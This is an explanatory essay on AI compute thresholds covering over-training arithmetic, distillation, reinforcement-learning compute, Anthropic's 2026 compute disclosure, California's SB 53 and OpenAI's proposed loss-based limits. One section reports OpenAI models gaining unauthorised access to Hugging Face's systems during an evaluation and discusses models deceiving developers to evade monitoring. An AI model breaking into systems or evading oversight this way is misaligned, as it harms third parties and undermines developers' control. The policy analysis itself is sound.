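Training on more text can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared published versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on conversations, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

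To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters and added random noise to those parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more text. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, since it also changes the parameters and can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Beyond some point, the extra damage outweighs the benefit of the extra text.

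Developers can reduce the damage by fine-tuning with smaller updates, but the model then learns less from the new data. Even with the best update size for each of six fine-tuning tasks, longer pretraining eventually made the 30-million-parameter model worse at predicting general text after fine-tuning on four of them.

It is unclear how much this problem matters for larger models. In OLMo-1B it appeared above 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models, but those were trained on at most 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter, far fewer than Llama 3 8B had.

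Roberts and colleagues tested whether the problem cancelled out the benefit of over-training in their own experiments. After fine-tuning on three sets of science questions, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was somewhat lower, but still far above 20. On SciQ, when fine-tuning trained the models to predict only the answers, the best over-trained model scored 66.8% and the best compute-optimal one 57.6%.

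## What over-training does to each measure

Over-training increases a model's training compute without adding parameters. As a result, the parameter count underestimates how good the model is, and training compute overestimates it. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, shows roughly how large both errors are.

### An 8-billion-parameter model worked through

With the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the predicted loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is:

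1.817 + 0.173 (limited size) + 0.032 (limited text) = 2.022

The compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss has 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens. Its avoidable loss of 0.205 comes almost equally from limited size (0.105) and limited text (0.100). Llama 3 8B has about a quarter as many parameters but used 5.5 times as much training compute (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 1.3 × 10²³).

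These two errors are in different units. In compute-optimal training, parameters grow only as about the square root of compute, so a fourfold error in parameters is large. Someone who knew only that the model had 8 billion parameters, and assumed compute-optimal training, would guess 164 billion tokens, 7.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and a loss of 2.155, which is 0.133 too high. Someone who knew only the FLOP figure, and made the same assumption, would guess 81 billion parameters and a loss of 1.968, which is 0.054 too low. In terms of compute, the parameter count understates the model about 17-fold, and the operation count overstates it 5.5-fold.

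Meta similarly said when it released the model that larger models can match the performance of the small ones "with less training compute", as quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 3*.

The exact figures are uncertain because the formula is being applied far outside the data it was fitted to. DeepMind's runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Meta used. Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of training on much more text. If the loss from limited text were twice as large, the matching compute-optimal model would have 22 billion parameters and take 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. But Meta reported that its models were still improving steadily at 15 trillion tokens. If limited text added nothing to the loss, the match would have 55 billion parameters and take 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. In both cases the model's parameter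 count is still too low and its operation count too high.

The table repeats the calculation for other models. The 600-million-parameter model is one of the eight that the European Commission used to set its lower threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal match: parameters | Compute-optimal match: FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG (under-trained) | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 51 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
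| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 187 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 34 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Commission's model C | 600 million | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

The parameter count is too high for MT-NLG and too low for the other three. The operation count is too high for all four, because training a model on too little or too much data for its size wastes operations.

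*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as only pre-selecting models for a closer look. If so, a measure that overstates a model's capability leads to an unnecessary check, while one that understates it can mean that nobody checks the model.

False alarms can still involve large errors. Model C is above the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but a compute-optimal model could apparently match it with about an eightieth of its compute. This estimate is rough because Model C was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. The error is much smaller for large models, which developers over-train less. For Llama 3 70B, it is a factor of 1.7.

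### Compute thresholds and parameter floors

It might seem that a developer could avoid a compute threshold by training a small model for longer. Over-training has the opposite effect, because it takes more operations to reach the same loss. Suppose a developer wants the loss that a compute-optimal model reaches with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The formula gives these options, all with a predicted loss of 1.912:

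| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 156 billion | 13 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 78 billion | 95 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

Halving the model's size puts its training compute 26% over the threshold, and halving it again puts the compute at more than four times the threshold. To get below 10²⁵ FLOP with the same methods, the developer would have to accept a higher loss.

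Heim and Koessler assume that developers aim for the best ratio of parameters to data. Developers who over-train do not, which weakens the argument that a separate limit on parameters would add little, but not the argument that a limit on compute is hard to evade.

Many small models are under the EU's upper threshold because reaching it would take an enormous amount of text. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 208 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. It would need 2,080 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. Training it on 208 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would take 14 times the compute and lower its predicted loss by only 0.02, to 2.003. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

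A parameter floor is much easier to stay below. Biden's executive order set its floor at "tens of billions", which *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reads as more than 10 billion. A compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters would meet that part of the definition and Llama 3 8B would not, although the formula gives them the same loss. This difference had no practical effect here, because both models were far below the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

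The gain from over-training is limited. According to the formula, a model with 10 billion parameters and unlimited text would only match the loss of a compute-optimal model with 68 billion. Over-training could therefore let a developer match a mid-sized model while staying under a 10-billion-parameter floor, but not match a compute-optimal model several times larger than Chinchilla.

### Small models in the case against compute thresholds

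Critics of compute thresholds often point to small models that beat much larger ones. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Hooker cites a public leaderboard of open models. In about two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%, and a growing number of large models scored below them.

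This comparison sorts models by parameter count rather than training compute. Llama 3 8B took 17 times as much compute to train as Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, mostly because it was trained on more text. The formula predicts that the extra compute alone would lower the loss from 2.08 to 2.02, so part of the rise on the leaderboard probably came from over-training. That is an argument against parameter counts, because a regulator counting operations would have seen the increase in compute.

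Hooker also notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from 2023. This is a problem for operation counts because Gupta and colleagues list Falcon's training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times Llama's. That implies about 3.5 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, so Falcon was close to compute-optimal. Its predicted loss is 1.93, much lower than Llama's 2.02.

Over-training cannot explain why Llama won, because it wasted most of Llama's compute. With DeepMind's methods, Llama 3 8B would have been only as good as a compute-optimal model trained with 1/29 of Falcon's operations. If it was at least Falcon's equal, better methods must have made up the difference. Hooker credits such gains to cleaner data, fine-tuning and other techniques. (Leaderboard scores also depend on fine-tuning for the kinds of questions asked, so 29 is not a precise measure of progress in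 pretraining.)

Another of Hooker's examples is Aya 23 8B, from the Canadian company Cohere, which outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. BLOOM's developers trained it on about two tokens per parameter, so its predicted loss is about 2.00. An 8-billion-parameter model would need around 300 trillion tokens to match that. BLOOM's poor split between parameters and tokens explains why a model of Aya's size could come close, but the smaller model would also have needed better methods to win easily. Hooker compares the two models by parameters and gives no compute figure for Aya, so the example provides little evidence about operation counts.

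Gupta and colleagues argue that governments should pay more attention to data, since small models can match large ones when they have the right data. None of their main examples depends on over-training:

- UniLSeg, an image model with 170 million parameters, scores 81.7 to 73.4 against Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion, at marking the object that a phrase describes. The smaller model is more specialised.
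- Pixelfly, a method for training sparse networks, maintains accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, with fewer parameters and operations. The paper puts the average savings at 68% and 200%, but a saving of 200% is impossible, so the second figure must mean something else.
- Image classifiers improved from 81.8% to 84.4% on ImageNet in less than a year while the operations required fell by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. Those totals are far too small for training and appear to be the cost of processing one image.
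- A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at answering questions after its developers fine-tuned it to use retrieved documents.

The first and last examples show that a small model can be very good at one task, which you couldn't tell from either count. The Pixelfly example is evidence that operations become a worse guide as methods improve. The image-classifier example is weaker evidence, because it covers the compute used to run a model rather than to train one.

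Gupta and colleagues also write that parameters help only when there is enough data to fit them, so rules should consider the two together. An operation count already combines parameters with the amount of data, since it multiplies N by D. Their more persuasive objection is that the count does not measure the quality or content of the data.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers one more reason to find methods that use less compute. Thresholds may encourage better algorithms in this way, but a developer who over-trains uses more compute than necessary to reach the same performance.

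### What neither count records

Llama 3 8B might predict text as well as a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters, but it would be much easier to use. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lists the memory needed for Llama 3 8B's parameters as 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 8 gigabytes at 8 bits, excluding working memory. At 4 bits, they would need about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The larger model's parameters would need 68 gigabytes at 16 bits and 17 gigabytes at 4 bits.

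A parameter count indicates how much memory a model needs, because memory is proportional to size. But a legal floor on parameters exempts smaller models as less risky, even though more people can run them. A count of training operations doesn't show how much memory a model needs, since a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer can have the same total.

People can share the smallest models as easily as any other file. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* describes a model that takes up 173 megabytes and generates up to 466 tokens per second on an iPad Pro, or 40 million a day. Its training used about 4.1 trillion tokens, nearly 14,000 per parameter, but only 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's lower threshold. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

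Smaller models also need less compute per attempt, so they can make more attempts. Roberts and colleagues made some of their forecasts for an inference budget just large enough to run Chinchilla once or an 8-billion-parameter model eight times. Extra attempts help when only one has to succeed, as when someone is trying to break into a system. Searching among possible answers can even let a smaller model beat a larger one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a case in which Meta's Llama 3.2 1B outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

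*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra compute at inference could make a model below a training threshold as capable as those above it. A threshold that included inference would be harder to apply because it would depend on how people used the model. The paper also notes that the gains level off without further research, so a user with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to make good use of most of it. Over-training reduces the compute needed to reach that limit but does not remove it.

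How much this adds to risk depends on the type of harm. OpenAI worried that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 could be used for spam, scams and impersonation. For these harms, producing a lot of text cheaply may matter more than having the best model. But a thousand copies of a model may be of little use in helping someone design a new weapon if the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

Small models are also less dependable. *Less Is More* (2026), on building a mobile app around models that run on the phone, reports that small models fail differently from large ones. When asked for data in a fixed format, a small model may translate the labels, stop halfway or fill in the wrong values. These errors are a nuisance for app developers and would be for criminals too, although software can catch some of them.

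Small models also take less compute to modify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists low-compute fine-tuning as one problem for compute thresholds. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 14 hours on one A100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed. The 34-billion-parameter model would take two and a half days.

Under the EU's one-third rule, over-training also increases the amount of compute another company can use to modify a model before taking on a developer's duties. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule allows another 5 trillion, about 30 times the number needed to train a model of that size by the Chinchilla rule. For the 34-billion-parameter model with the same predicted loss, the limit would be only about 215 billion tokens.

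Some over-trained models may be harder to modify well. Springer and colleagues found damage after fine-tuning in a one-billion-parameter model trained on more than 2,500 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, at 1,875, is below that level, but many of the smallest models are far above it.

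## Why some frontier models fall below the legal thresholds

Better training methods can bring a model of a given quality under a compute threshold, but over-training cannot, because it makes the model smaller by using more operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is the threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

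### The same capability for fewer operations

Researchers use the term effective compute for training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If a new method needs a third of the operations to reach the same performance, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has the same effective compute as an older run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The legal thresholds are based on the unadjusted number of operations.

The effect on a fixed threshold depends heavily on how fast these improvements come. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at three assumed rates of progress.

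| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 8 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

Biden's executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, a little over three years before McCandlish's statement. At the middle rate, a developer could now match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations at that time while staying below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

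Developers publish too little for outsiders to measure the current rate directly. Some evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This estimate can't be converted into a yearly saving in operations, because it measures progress in capability, some of which may come from larger training runs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

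### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary pretraining shows a model only which token came next, while a teacher can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Because the student gets much more information at each position, it can become more capable than it would with the same amount of ordinary training.

In a 2025 analysis written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI used DistilBERT to illustrate how much compute distillation can save. This early student model kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The teacher, BERT, was tiny by current standards, so the 3% figure may not apply to modern systems. But distillation has spread to large models. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train the small and mid-sized versions of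 Llama 4.

The compute for distillation comes from three places, and rules typically count only the student's own training. Suppose a teacher has 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, and a student with 40 billion parameters learns from it on 10 trillion tokens:

| Step | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Running the teacher on the student's training text | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
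| Training the student | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

The three steps together take slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, but the student's training takes less than a quarter of 10²⁵. Adding the compute used to run the teacher would put the student just over 10²⁵.

A reasonable argument for leaving out the teacher's training is that one teacher can serve many students, and counting its full training for each of them would put even very weak students above the threshold. The omission matters more when a company distils another company's model than when it distils its own, because a company that distils its own model already has duties as the teacher's developer if the teacher is above the threshold. New York's original RAISE Act had a clause for distilled models, but the amended law dropped it.

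### Synthetic data and reward models

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and notes that Phi-4 is an extreme case. The EU counts this compute toward its threshold if the data is not public, but Biden's order did not count it.

Training compute is harder to count when models produce something other than training text. Kimi K2's developers used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also grade and filter existing text, or add missing steps to a mathematics problem. This work uses compute and improves the final model, but current counting rules do not clearly cover it.

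Compute counts also omit reward models, even under the EU's rules. These are separate models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and better scoring produces a better final model. Training one can involve generating millions of answers. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

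### A small amount of reinforcement learning

Compute used for reinforcement learning on the model itself counts toward the thresholds in the state laws, but each operation may add far more capability than one in pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The comparison is partly guesswork because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and some of the gain may come from the additional compute o1 spends on each answer.

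DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented example. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that using the same compute for more pretraining would have reduced the avoidable loss by only about 3%, even though both uses would add the same number of FLOP to the total.

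This gap may narrow. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute. By 2025, compute for reasoning training, which relies on reinforcement learning, was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If both trends continued, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pretraining compute would match it in roughly four to seven months. It would then add substantially to the totals that regulators count and push more models over the thresholds.

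Epoch AI and its co-authors still expect the developers that spend the most compute to produce the most capable models. They note that if only pretraining algorithms were improving, regulators could simply update the threshold from time to time. They see a harder problem in the newer methods, because nobody understands well how much each one contributes or how they interact.

### What Anthropic disclosed

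McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper with Kaplan, made the statement on 4 December 2026, the same day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the statement. According to McCandlish, outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, and some 2026 models used well under 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of the recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more compute alone. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

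McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The low totals therefore do not come from counting only pretraining.

The statement does not list the models below 10²⁶ or give a total for any of them. It also does not specify whether Anthropic counted synthetic data, or the training of any larger model from which a Claude model learned. Without parameter and token counts, nobody outside the company can check the figures with the 6ND formula.

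"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of AI models, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and revised the guess after the disclosure:

| Nesov's guess for Opus 4 models | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
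|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| After the disclosure | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The two rows describe the same models but differ by a factor of four. Nesov worked backwards from prices, hardware and likely profit margins, so even the revised row is speculative. Still, the gap shows how inaccurate outside estimates of a closed model's training compute can be.

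Many of the Claude models below the American threshold are probably above the European one. McCandlish said that lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would bring more of them under regulation, which would be true only if some of them took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company with one model above 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", but many of its duties apply only to its models above that threshold. For example, it must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but not when it releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable that model is.

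The disclosure also affects plans for international monitoring. Under the simplified formula in Shavit's 2023 proposal, finding a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,600 chip inspections a year, and finding one of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 25,000. backslashN worried about proposals that would publish advances in algorithms and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, some may escape monitoring. Nesov was less alarmed, because whether smaller clusters are enough depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

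### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). According to 凤凰网's summary of the December statement, McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ compute threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules, but the text of the law suggests a different reason.

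SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days if it involves one of the developer's frontier models. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
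- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face did not cause harm of that kind. The first three categories would not have applied even if the threshold had been 10²⁵ or there had been no threshold.

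The fourth category is more open to argument because it requires no injury or damage. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was instead testing how well its models could hack, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding that kind of evaluation. But a report would also have required evidence that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased a catastrophic risk.

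The compute threshold could have been a second, independent reason that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. If the models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, they were not frontier models under the law, which encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving other models. OpenAI had said that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Without knowing their training compute, nobody outside the company can tell whether they were above or below the threshold.

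A lower threshold could have made a difference before the incident. Large developers must regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. If the models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have brought them under that requirement.

OpenAI's proposal for closing the gap would also change the definition of an incident. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. The law would apply to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, so an incident could qualify without any death, injury or billion-dollar loss.

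State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier SB 1047 instead. That bill would not have solved the problem of efficiently trained models, because it used the same 10²⁶ threshold and added a minimum cost.

### What California's review recommends

California published a review of its AI safety laws on 18 November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

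None of those recommendations would change the threshold number of operations, but two would make it less important. Standards for "all AI companies" would, taken literally, apply to companies above and below the threshold, and wider incident reporting would address the part of SB 53 that excluded the Hugging Face incident. The number may be reconsidered soon, because California's Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendation on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, also treats which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to settle.

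### Should the line move to 10²⁵?

Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. In June 2026 the company published two policy frameworks, one of which would let governments block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Since then it has also recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models from large developers.

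McCandlish argues for lowering the threshold because one set at 10²⁶ may miss capable models. McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot confirm this without their figures. If Anthropic is right, then of two equally capable models, the one from the less efficient developer is more likely to exceed the current threshold.

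David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would cover far more than the leading laboratories. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

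At the end of November, Sacks added that smaller companies would find the costs harder to absorb, which could give the largest laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's disclosure four days later showed that this figure describes the frontier as a whole poorly. A few of the largest models may be near 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic's models that advanced the frontier took less than a tenth of that.

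Sacks's claim about the price is better supported. At the low rental prices used in earlier estimates, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Arcee AI used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain Trinity Large. If the compute it uses for training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier pretraining, Arcee would reach 10²⁵ in about 15 to 17 months.

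A startup that used 10²⁵ operations to train a model would not necessarily fall under the rules, though, because Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If a revenue limit like SB 53's applied to every duty, a company the size of Arcee would be exempt however much compute it used. The effect on startups depends at least as much on how a bill defines a large developer as on its compute threshold.

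Supporters of compute thresholds also want to spare small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, calls thresholds "the best tool we have to reduce the burden of AI regulation". Newsom had asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks, regardless of the cost and number of computations. Under such a law, regulators would need some way to find the risky systems, and might require tests from developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

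The lower a compute threshold is, the less it protects small developers. The best openly available models are already close to 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so another 3 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning or private synthetic data would put it over. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ would leave such models well below it, but most of this year's Claude models would also fall below it.

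### How many models would each line catch?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP compute threshold by the end of 2028.

These numbers partly support Sacks's worry, because a rule meant for a handful of leading systems would come to cover a hundred or more. They do not support the phrase "most of Silicon Valley", because the forecast counts models worldwide and one developer can account for many of them. If a company keeps training the same model and releases several versions, each version may count separately, since the compute for the original run carries over.

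With two years to go, the evidence for the forecast is mixed. Llama 3.1 405B passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash and Arcee's Trinity Large, all from 2026, were below it after pretraining. The outcome will probably depend on closed developers. Anthropic's models seem to fit the forecast, since at least some of them are between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

The disclosure suggests that forecasts of how many models will exceed the higher American threshold may be too high if they rely on outside estimates. Analysts who put several Claude models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov did, would have counted them as above the threshold when they were probably below it. However, better methods do not always lead to smaller runs, because a developer can use the saved compute to train a more capable model. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company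 has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 15 times the American threshold.

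## Loss, capability tests and other measures proposed instead

A compute threshold is based on how much compute a developer uses in training, while loss measures a result of that training. A limit on loss could therefore cover an efficiently trained model that stays below a compute threshold.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He argued that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that other methods mostly put it to use. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible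 milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with different points on the curve:

| Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
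| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

The last row is a forecast. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki admits that he does not know what will appear next and treats this as a reason for a limit. Tests can only detect abilities that someone has thought to test for, but a falling loss might give warning of others.

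Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code, so it is hard to say how large a step from 0.76 to 0.70 would be. The step would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. According to 杨's report, Pachocki also acknowledges this problem and expects small reductions near the minimum to bring large gains in intelligence.

### Why the curve bends in 2026

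Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times.

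The difference between the two rates matters for any limit near 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model, which METR left out of the fit, had already reached 0.732. OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about 11 weeks at the faster rate and about 17 months at the slower one.

Capability scores did not speed up at the same point, on either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, or METR's own index. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. Both indices let models write at length, so scores could rise while the loss barely changed. Techkoll stresses that this is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

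gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation for the bend itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 it fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the recent fall was catching up and may not continue. The figures fit this account, since Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports a worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small.

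METR's updated analysis found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had already been falling in earlier years. This is some evidence for gw's explanation, because a developer whose pretraining had not stalled would have less to catch up on.

### Anthropic's three objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to basing a limit on it.

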